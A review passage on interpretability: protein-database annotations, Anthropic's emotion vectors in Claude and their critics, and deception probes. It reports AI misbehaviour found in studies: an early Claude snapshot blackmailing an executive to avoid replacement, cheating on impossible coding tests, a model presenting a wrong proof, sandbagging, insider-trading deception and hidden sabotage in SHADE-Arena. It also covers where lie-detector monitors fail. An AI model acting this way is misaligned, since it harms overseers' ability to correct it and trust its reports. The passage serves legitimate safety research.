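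They also checked the experts' annotations. Classifiers built on several DNA models had flagged 305 regions outside the marked prophages, and the researchers reviewed the genes in every one by hand:

| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Other mobile DNA | 47 |
| Unlikely phage | 31 |

The protein studies need a count like this. About 7 percent of the apparent errors were likely gaps in the annotations, or 37 percent including possible gaps. Most were doubtful or wrong, so the B2GFH1 case does not justify treating every false positive as a missing annotation. However, the review covered the classifiers' predictions, not those of the Evo 2 feature. It also relied on existing gene annotations, and no laboratory tested whether the 22 regions can produce a virus.

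Laboratory data gave a clearer negative result for models of cells, which learn from measurements of gene activity. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) found that between 29 and 59 percent of the features in two such models, Geneformer and scGPT, matched entries in databases of gene functions, pathways and interactions, a higher rate than Simon and Zou's. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov switched features off and compared the effects with experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of genes. The direction of change matched 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

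Kendiukhov concludes that the models encode which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. Genes in the same pathway are often active together, so a feature that encodes only this pattern can match the pathway's database entry very well. Comparing the feature with the database then makes it look better than it is, and adding the missing annotations wouldn't fix this.

### One database with two readings

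Swiss-Prot is a boundary object because curators and modellers both use it but interpret its empty fields differently. To a curator, an empty field means that nobody has recorded anything there yet. The modeller's scoring code converts it to a zero, the same value it would give a site that biologists had tested and found inactive.

The filled fields also change as curators add new findings. In Lindsey's phage study, 55 percent of the functions that the phage database missed came from matching entries that biologists deposited after 2020, when the database already existed. Modellers usually download one release and keep it, so two teams with different releases could give the same feature different scores, or even different names.

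Gaps in Swiss-Prot are unlikely to explain why features covered 143 concepts and neurons 15, since the same gaps affected both. They matter much more when judging one feature or comparing two good methods, where the method that finds more unrecorded sites may score worse. Modellers could reduce the problem by giving each site one of three labels (present, tested and absent, or unknown) and leaving the unknown sites out of the score. But biologists rarely publish the functions they looked for and didn't find, so few sites would be labelled tested and absent.

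Experts can also learn from the network. When researchers taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, nobody could say exactly what the players had learned. A model-derived correction to a protein database is much easier to judge, because it is a claim about one position in one protein, and a curator can accept or reject it without knowing anything about autoencoders.

But curators would need evidence besides the feature. If they added annotations because a model's feature was active, later features would score well partly because they agreed with earlier ones, and the database would no longer be an independent check. InterPro provided separate evidence for B2GFH1. Where no such source exists, curators could record that an annotation came from a model, so that modellers can exclude it when they score the next model.

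## Emotion words in Claude and the objections of emotion researchers

In Anthropic's study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions in the activations of the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to words such as "calm" and "desperate". They changed the model's behaviour by steering along these directions, and called the result "functional emotions". Claude wrote the labelled examples for the study itself, whereas the labels in Swiss-Prot come from biologists who had nothing to do with the protein models that researchers now compare with them. Psychologists and philosophers have disputed the phrase "functional emotions" since the study appeared in April 2026, and emotion researchers don't agree among themselves about what an emotion is.

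### Stories as the definition of an emotion

The team started from its own list of 171 words, for which the paper gives no source. About ten are words for anger, from "annoyed" to "irate", and the list has both "hope" and "hopeful". It also has "sleepy", "stubborn", "kind" and "stuck", which many psychologists wouldn't count as emotions.

The team turned each word into a vector in four steps:

1. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice or a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The model had to convey the emotion through behaviour, body language, dialogue, thoughts and setting.
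2. The team ran each story through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.
4. They took a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which the activations varied (enough to explain half the variance), and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

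In symbols, the vector for emotion $e$ is

$$v_e = (I - UU^\top)(\bar{a}_e - \bar{a})$$

where $\bar{a}_e$ is the average activation for that emotion's stories, $\bar{a}$ is the average across emotions, and the columns of $U$ are the directions found in neutral text. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, and the averages are (4,2) for fear, (0,2) for joy and (2,5) for calm. The overall average is (2,3), so fear minus the average is (2,−1). If neutral text varies only in the second number, the last step removes that part and leaves (2,0). Because of the subtraction, each vector depends on the whole list. More words for joy would move the average, and the vector for fear with it.

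The team checked the stories by reading ten for each of thirty emotions, or about 0.15 percent of the roughly 205,000. The operational definition of "desperate" is therefore whatever Sonnet 4.5 writes when asked to show a desperate person without saying so. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted this definition because they were looking for what the model associates with the word. But if the model's associations with "smug" are odd, the stories and the vector will both reflect them, and generating more stories with the same model won't reveal the problem.

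The choice of which model writes the stories makes a difference. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, then read both sets. In Claude, the main axis along which the emotion vectors differ had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is). The peak correlations in the open models were between 0.72 and 0.83, whichever stories they read.

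The result for arousal, the intensity of an emotion, was less robust. In Claude, the second axis correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of arousal. In the open models, the correlation reached 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's stories, but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's. A researcher with only the Apertus stories might have concluded that these models hardly represent arousal.

### What the vectors predict and change

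Sofroniew and colleagues first checked that the vectors respond to emotions that a prompt implies but doesn't name. They wrote 12 prompts, such as one from a user who forgot their mother's birthday (guilt), and the matching vector generally responded strongly. In another test, a cheerful user reports taking Tylenol and feeling great. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, so it was responding to more than the user's happy words.

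The team next tested preferences by listing 64 activities, asking the model to choose between the two in every possible pair, and turning the choices into Elo scores, as in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" on the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, enough for the model to choose it about 77 percent of the time over an activity that previously had the same score. Steering with "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points. Across 35 vectors, the steering effect closely followed the original correlation between activation and score (r = 0.85).

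This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices, but weaker evidence of anything like a mood. The team steered only on the words that described the activity, so the model may just have read those words as describing something blissful.

The best-known result comes from a test in which Claude plays Alex, a company's email assistant. Alex learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the finished model recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. They steered with a strength of 5 percent of the activations' typical size:

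| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate", or towards "calm" | 0% |

Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't come from steering in general or from negative emotion in general. Suppressing "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few moral reservations.

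On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when steered strongly towards it. In one example of steering towards "desperate", the model wrote calm, methodical prose as it cheated, so the transcript showed no sign of desperation.

Later experiments with human labels and stricter controls found smaller effects, though on a much less dramatic task, classifying sentiment. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) studied two small Qwen2.5 models, using eight emotions from GoEmotions, a public collection of comments labelled by people. Removing the emotion directions made the models worse at telling positive tweets from negative ones, by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions that changed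 the activations by the same amount. On film reviews, the extra loss was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The paper concludes that its results "do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism".

### What Anthropic claimed

By "functional emotions", Sofroniew and colleagues mean that the model expresses itself and behaves somewhat as a person would under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They say that this doesn't imply any subjective experience, and they point out several differences from human emotion themselves:

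- A language model has no body, so it has no racing heart or stress hormones.
- The same vectors serve for the user, for fictional characters and for the Assistant (the character that Claude plays in a conversation).
- The vectors are local. They follow whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

The team also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues that included characters who hid their feelings or talked about something else, and the probe performed well above chance on held-out dialogues of the same kind. But the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little emotional content, and the team treated this as a negative result.

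They therefore recommend reading the study as evidence that models represent emotion concepts which influence their behaviour, not that models feel emotions as people do. They add that this distinction may not matter for understanding the model's behaviour, and that they find it useful to say the model exhibits functional emotions. Most of the criticism is about attributing functional emotions to the model.

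### Variable brains and a consistent vector

The psychologists Amit Goldenberg of Harvard and James Gross of Stanford replied in June with *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026). They say that emotions have at least two functions. Emotions help a person interpret a situation, for example as threatening, and they reorganise the person's processing in response. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Goldenberg and Gross grant, with reservations, that Claude does something like the first, but find that it doesn't do the second.

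Goldenberg and Gross base their reservation on neuroscience. A 2012 meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies found that categories such as fear and anger did not consistently activate particular brain regions, and later work found that the patterns vary between people and occasions. Goldenberg and Gross argue that a consistent fear vector therefore looks more like a learned representation of meaning than a flexible emotional process.

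The human evidence shows that a creature can have emotions without consistent signatures, but this doesn't mean that a system with consistent signatures lacks emotions. Some of the variation is also between people, and that part has no counterpart within Sonnet 4.5, which is a single network with one set of weights. Variability doesn't clearly separate emotions from word meanings either, since one of the papers that Goldenberg and Gross cite as evidence of variability reports that the brain's representations of emotion *words* are also widely distributed.

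Anthropic's method would also have produced a single vector per emotion no matter how much the instances varied. If half the fear stories had the activation (4,0) and the other half (0,4), the average would be (2,2), which resembles neither. So the existence of a fear vector is poor evidence that Claude always represents fear the same way, and the critics are right to object if anyone reads it that way. Comparing the activations from individual stories could settle this. If fear in a story about an eviction differs from fear in a story about a fence as much as it differs from anger, the network varies in roughly the way the critics describe.

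### Concepts, states and actors

The conclusion that the vectors represent meanings, not emotional states, is close to what Anthropic had already written. Goldenberg and Gross prefer to call them "abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts", and Anthropic calls them representations of emotion concepts throughout the original paper. The remaining dispute is whether such representations should be called "functional emotions" once they influence behaviour.

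"The meaning of a word" is too narrow a description of what the emotion vectors represent. The stories were supposed to avoid the word, and the Tylenol result depends on knowing what a dangerous dose is. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that vectors extracted from images selectively shift the emotions that three vision-language models predict. But covering both pictures and words doesn't make a concept an emotion, since a person can recognise fear in a photograph without being afraid.

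The philosopher Iwan Williams makes a similar point using the example of actors, who have to keep track of a character's pain to play it but aren't in pain themselves. In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), he asks whether language models have functional valence, meaning states that play the causal role of pleasure and displeasure whether or not anyone feels them. One of his criteria is "mineness", the difference between being in pain and believing that somebody is. Anthropic found that the same vectors were active for the Assistant, the user and characters in stories, and also when a user asked the Assistant to act sad. Williams thinks this fits beliefs about characters' emotions, or role-play, at least as well as it fits the model's own emotions.

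Williams acknowledges that the model might handle the Assistant's emotions differently, through a mechanism nobody has found yet. Anthropic replies that the Assistant is the character that carries out tasks, so representations of its desperation have real consequences. Williams largely accepts this as far as safety is concerned, but notes that the two readings imply different triggers and remedies for dangerous behaviour.

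### Does a fixed architecture settle the question?

On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross write that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, with no narrowing of attention, no acceleration and no lasting shift in how the model weighs information. The first part is true of the architecture, but the rest doesn't follow from it. In a transformer, the weight that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is proportional to

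$$\exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers calculated from the two tokens' activations. Adding a fear vector to the activations can therefore change where the model attends, with the same architecture and the same trained weights. (A brain's wiring doesn't change much in the half second it takes to get frightened, either.) Whether fear makes a model attend to threats at the expense of everything else is something one has to measure.

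Speed is similar. Every token goes through the same layers, so fear can't make a model finish a pass sooner, but the model can write more or less reasoning before it acts. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) summarises some evidence on this from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Steering with negative emotion vectors made the model deliberate more, and steering with positive ones made it take destructive actions more often. That looks like the kind of change the critics asked for, but steering with a "perfectionist" personality vector had the same effect as the negative emotions, and perfectionism isn't an emotion.

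An October experiment measured a change in decision-making more precisely. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, extracted a fear direction from a vision-language model using emotional scenes without any damaged buildings, then added it while the model judged which buildings were unsafe after an earthquake. Signal detection theory separates two reasons why such judgements might change:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

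Here $H$ is the share of unsafe buildings the model flags, $F$ is the share of other buildings it flags, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model is better at telling unsafe buildings from the others. A lower $c$ means it flags buildings on weaker evidence.

Without steering, the model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the other 28. With the fear direction, it flagged 28 of the 37. The criterion $c$ fell from 1.35 to −0.16 and $d'$ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. Together these values imply about 10 false alarms, so fear made the model more willing to flag buildings but no better at telling which were unsafe. Neither random directions nor a happiness direction had a significant effect.

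This shows that researchers can measure such changes, but it probably wouldn't persuade the critics, because a vector that only represents "danger" would also make a model more likely to answer "unsafe".

To accept that a machine has an emotion, Goldenberg and Gross want to see interpretable changes in attention, in processing speed, and in the type and likelihood of responses. These changes must be sustained and affect several systems, beyond a shift in the probability of the next token. Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body or conscious feeling. They believe that a fear can be collective, spread over many people, and they would accept an equally unusual emotion in a machine.

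Williams lists more specific effects from research on people and animals. Bad moods draw attention to threats, bring back bad memories, increase sensitivity to losses, and bias the interpretation of ambiguous signals. To test the last effect, researchers teach an animal to approach one cue for a reward and avoid another to escape punishment, then present a cue halfway between the two. Animals in a bad state more often treat the halfway cue as a sign of punishment. None of the three studies that Williams assesses, including Anthropic's, tested for any of these biases. A version of the cue test for language models could use meaningless symbols, which would make it harder to explain the result by the meaning of the word "fear".

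The critics' case is strongest on the requirement that changes be sustained. Anthropic steered the model throughout the blackmail test, so any persistence came from the experimenters. They could instead steer during one early message, stop, and check whether the model still behaves differently ten messages later. If it does, they would also need to rule out the simpler explanation that the model is responding to the frantic text it wrote while steered.

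### Emotions or situations

Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, worries instead that a vector for "desperate" may track a situation, such as having few options and little time left, rather than an emotion, because people describe situations in emotional language. Peiris suggests that the model then does whatever usually follows in such a situation, and that steering works only to the extent that the emotion and the situation occur together.

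Anthropic avoided part of this problem by using the same 100 topics for all 171 emotions, so the eviction notice appears in the calm stories as often as in the desperate ones. But Anthropic also instructed the model to convey the emotion through the situation, and the model presumably gave the desperate tenants fewer options than the calm ones.

Peiris cites an episode in which Mythos Preview tries to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rises, then falls when the model settles on a trivial trick, and the "satisfied" vector rises as it presents an incorrect proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer anomalous if the vectors are emotions. This seems unconvincing because people are often pleased with wrong answers. The result about paranoia and perfectionism is better evidence, because an emotion and a personality trait that have the same effect may both correspond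 to a situation that calls for care.

The proposed test is to run the emotion probes on episodes where the model concealed what it had done. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features and written descriptions of the activations. If the features respond but the emotion probes do not, a monitor for desperation would miss some of the worst behaviour.

### Emotions made from concepts

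Whether "only a concept" counts as an objection depends on one's theory of emotion. Roughly, basic emotion theory holds that a few emotions such as fear have their own biological mechanisms. Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain constructs each instance of an emotion by using learned concepts to interpret the body's signals and the situation. The dispute is much older than the vectors, and Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) were still answering an attempt to reconcile the two theories in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*.

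*The Concept Is Not the State*, a blog essay by someone who did graduate research on emotion, applies the constructionist view to Claude. It compares Anthropic's method to experiments in which people choose from a list of emotion words. Cultures appear to agree more in those experiments than when people use their own words. By this argument, a team that starts with 171 labels and finds 171 vectors has only recovered the categories it started with. The newsletter *The Anthropic Problem* similarly argues that categories should emerge from observed behaviour. This criticism applies to the number and boundaries of the vectors but doesn't explain away the steering results, which the essay accepts.

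Despite its title, the essay then concedes that Claude uses learned concepts to construct a local response to its context, much as people do on the constructionist account. A constructionist can still object that Claude lacks a body, whose signals the concepts are supposed to make sense of. Goldenberg and Gross can't easily make that objection because, although they rely on constructionist evidence about variability in the brain, they have said that lacking a body isn't disqualifying.

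Other researchers define emotions by what they do. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes Ralph Adolphs and Daniel Andler's view that emotions are central states with systematic causal relations to perception, thought and behaviour, regardless of how they feel. Barrett (2017) had already criticized Adolphs's approach in *Functionalism cannot save the classical view of emotion*. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust defends the functional usage by comparing it to "memory", a word people apply to laptops without supposing that laptops recall the past as people do. She would still prefer a different word for what Claude has, but says better options are hard to find.

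### Two definitions that met too late

Probe builders in linguistics could compare rival treebanks, but here each side brought a reasonable definition that largely decided the answer. Anthropic's definition requires humanlike behaviour produced by emotion concepts, which one would expect from a model trained on human writing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that imitation alone would lead us to expect the vectors to exist and have the right labels. Goldenberg and Gross's definition requires a reorganisation of processing, which includes the collective emotions they study and excludes Claude on the present evidence.

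The two sides also met only after publication. The Anthropic study's sixteen authors all list the company as their affiliation. They thank Nanda, Potts and members of Goodfire's interpretability team, among others, for comments on drafts, but don't identify anyone as an emotion researcher. They had clearly read some emotion research, since they compare their results with human ratings and mention the theory of constructed emotion.

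The psychologists' reply contains slips that an engineer would have caught in conversation. It attributes the 72 percent to raising "desperate" while suppressing "calm", but Anthropic steered with one vector at a time. It also gives curiosity as an example of the 171 concepts, though "curious" isn't on the list. The claim about fixed processing is more serious, because an engineer could have explained in a few minutes what is fixed and what isn't.

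In return, the psychologists could have suggested measurements that would have been easy for Anthropic to make once it had the vectors and the steering code, such as how long the model reasons before it acts, or whether fear makes it dwell on irrelevant threats. They would also have had to say in advance how large and how lasting a change counts as reorganisation, which their reply does not specify.

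## Deception as a target for safety probes

A vector for desperation may help predict when a model will cheat, but many safety researchers would rather know whether the model is deceiving them. A capable model that wanted to look safe could give good answers in every test, and its outputs might never reveal the deception. Probe builders can draw on philosophers' definitions of lying and deception, but most of these depend on what the speaker believes or intends, which a transcript doesn't contain.

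### Lying, deceiving and being wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying with four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. Philosophers have objected to each condition. *Lying and Deception* mentions several who argue that lying does not require an intention to deceive.

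Deception covers more than lying. Joseph Ellin's definition, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, includes true statements that mislead, actions that give a false impression, and withholding information so that someone draws a wrong conclusion. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. Mary hasn't lied under the traditional definition, but she is trying to deceive John.

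Neither deception nor lying requires a false output. Suppose a coding agent runs a test that passes, but a bug in the reporting tool makes it report a failure. If the agent believes the report and tells the user that the test passed, intending to mislead them, its statement is true but still a lie. If the tool instead wrongly reports a pass and the agent repeats it, the statement is an honest error, so a false output isn't sufficient for a lie either. A dataset that labels false answers as lies and true answers as honest would mislabel both cases.

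AI researchers have added their own definitions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) covers "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intention.

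| Concept | Belief required | Statement or act | Intention required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (traditional) | That the statement is false | A statement to another person | That the person believe it |
| Lie (without intent) | That the statement is false | A statement | None |
| Deception (Ellin) | None in particular | A misleading truth, an act or an omission | Only when deliberate |
| Strategic deception | Some idea of what the other party will come to believe | Any | To cause a false belief for some further end |
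| Knowing falsehood | That the statement is false | An assertion in the model's reply | None |

A perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would miss Mary. It might also flag an actor on stage, who says false things without wanting the audience to believe them.

### What would count as a belief

Anyone who labels a model's statement a lie has to say what the model believes, and it isn't obvious that a network has beliefs at all. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like.

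- *Accuracy.* On simple, settled facts that the model should know, the representation should mostly mark true sentences as true. Otherwise it can't help to explain why the model does so well.
- *Coherence.* It should respect logic and survive rephrasing. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.05.
- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading it should work for cities, numbers and people.
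- *Use.* The model should rely on it when producing output. If researchers edit the representation from true to false, the model's answers should get worse in the way one would expect from a false belief.

Earlier probes failed on the second condition. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements well, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in sentences without "not".

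Coherence alone isn't enough either, because "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easy to verify" can be about as coherent as "true". But researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. Uniformity is in some doubt, because other researchers have found different truth directions for positive and negative sentences about cities. Use is the hardest to test, because honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs but use them differently.

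Smith and colleagues take a looser standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. By this standard, a model could believe something without any tidy internal representation of it, so a probe that found nothing would be weak evidence that the belief was absent.

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions apply at a single moment and don't specify how stable a model's beliefs must be over time. This gap matters for lie detection because researchers usually establish what a model believes by asking it in a neutral conversation, then assume it still believes the same thing in the conversation where it says the opposite.

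### Apollo Research's probes

The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues trained several of them on very simple texts. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe three sets:

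- *Instructed pairs.* Scientific facts, each following either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest.
- *Role-plays.* Short scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.
- *Self-description.* The single question "Are you being deceptive?", answered once with yes and once with no. The resulting direction worked better backwards, so the team reversed it.

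By this account, the facts in the first set are true under both instructions, so that probe learned "deception" without any false statements in its training data. This would be odd for a lie detector but makes some sense if the target is an intention to deceive.

The test settings were closer to safety teams' concerns. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses four of them: role-plays, two stages of an insider-trading scenario, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The language model GPT-4o labelled the responses as honest, ambiguous or deceptive.

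The probe scores each token of a response and averages the scores,

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (w \cdot h_t + b)$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. It flags the response if $s$ is above a threshold. The team set the threshold on ordinary chat responses, aiming to flag 1 percent of them, and reported that the probe then caught at least 96 percent of the deceptive responses.

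Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, pooled over all the ordinary responses, instead of each response's average score. With the correction, detection on the role-plays fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

A small example shows how the mistake could matter. Suppose that 97 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each, all with low scores, and three have only five tokens each, all with high scores. The high-scoring tokens make up 0.15 percent of the total, so a threshold that 1 percent of tokens exceed will be low, and the detector will flag all three short responses. The false-positive rate is then 3 percent instead of the intended 1 percent. Whatever the cause was in Apollo's data, the corrected threshold must be higher, so the original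 96 percent came with a false-positive rate above 1 percent.

Even the corrected figure would be hard to use alone. If 10 of 10,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch about 7 of them and flag about 100 honest ones.

The probes also do badly on some kinds of falsehood. Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer factual questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. When the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, Apollo's instructed-pairs probe had an AUC of 0.86 on Llama 3.3 70B. But in that test, the system prompt alone was enough to distinguish true answers from false ones. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character's prompt, the AUC fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The role-play probe's AUC fell less, from 0.94 to 0.82. Further tests suggest that both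 probes partly track whether a response follows instructions.

Whether this is a failure depends on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, because the user is exposed to the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for stating it. On the traditional definition, a model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request isn't lying. A probe that ranks true answers as more deceptive than false ones fails on either definition.

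### Why labelled deception is scarce

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know are deceptive. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody has enough of them, and give three reasons.

Apparent deception can be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Safety teams most fear the poker player's kind of deception. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To tell the two kinds apart, researchers have to change what the other party appears to believe and see whether the behaviour adapts.

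Apparent deception can also be role-play. In MASK, a widely used honesty test, one prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility, with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label this response dishonest. When asked directly, larger and newer Google models generally described most types of MASK prompt as implausible as real instructions. Apollo's insider-trading test is ambiguous in the same way, because it tells the model to be a trading bot with an elaborate backstory.

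A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. When Gemini says "I am Qwen" after being told that it is, it may be sincere, even though the statement is false and Gemini contradicts it in other conversations.

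Ordinary labelling errors add to these problems. Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors, includes a set in which models give wrong answers to questions about dangerous science, supposedly to avoid helping a user do harm. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the answer key for the responses of Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with the key on 13 percent of the responses labelled honest and 34 percent of those labelled lies, so many of the supposed lies may have been correct answers. The checking model also makes mistakes, but the researchers' spot checks found a comparable error rate in the underlying questions.

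Smith and colleagues consider five remedies and think that all of them are worth pursuing but none is enough:

1. *Look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.* These are easier to produce, and a detector could still catch a schemer by questioning it. But the researcher still has to know what the model believes, and whether role-play counts.
2. *Take labels from the model's written reasoning.* If the model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is clear. A detector tested only on such cases might detect the writing and miss a model that plans silently.
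3. *Fine-tune a model to hold a secret belief.* One then has to check that it really holds the belief, which is the original problem again.
4. *Study deception in real use.* An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence than words alone. Real cases also have more innocent explanations.
5. *Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises.* It might, but nobody can show that it has without the hard cases.

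*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a typical version of the first remedy. In one part of Liars' Bench, a reply counts as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This rule excludes honest errors, but it doesn't establish whether a model that lies on request has anything in common with one that lies on its own initiative.

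The evidence on whether lie detectors can catch spontaneous deception is discouraging. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector for Llama 3.3 70B with an overall AUC of 0.98. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses in the test were spontaneous, and the rest followed an instruction to deceive. On the spontaneous responses alone, the detector's AUC was 0.72 or 0.53, depending on whose responses the researchers used to train it.

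### Results from 2026

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, combined the second and third remedies. They built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a bad trait. One kind believes that the user is a woman, uses this belief where relevant, and denies it when asked. The team kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the belief.

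They also checked that the belief affected other behaviour. When a user asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", one of these models wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. In situations unlike those in training, the gender models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the secret belief 78 percent of the time. This is about as close to a verified lie as anyone has come, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is circular. Showing that a model is lying requires some existing way to detect the lie, so the test excludes the lies that are hardest to detect.

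They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's method had a median of 0.85 when the same base models were prompted to lie, but scored 0.52 on the trained organisms. A new probe, which reads the model's activation as it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another language model that read the written reasoning did best on the organisms, at 0.82, but the team had selected the lies by reading that reasoning.

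Apollo's method also scored 0.5 when the researchers merely prompted an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret, so training wasn't the only cause. A probe trained on statements of fact may not work on a model that denies knowing something. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one tool among several, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

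Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reported much better results. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, in most of which the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the same conversation. This makes labelling easy, because the transcript establishes what the model believes. They also infer belief when the model gives a different answer once the researchers remove the pressure to lie, or when it could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

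Their probes read several layers and many tokens at once. The researchers also add a follow-up question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compare the probe's score when they fill in "No" with its score when they fill in "Yes". In SHADE-Arena, a test where some agents are told to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agent's actions. The difference was larger when 1 percent of innocent steps were flagged, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a leading open model. The researchers set the thresholds for flagging steps using the test data, so performance on new data could be lower.

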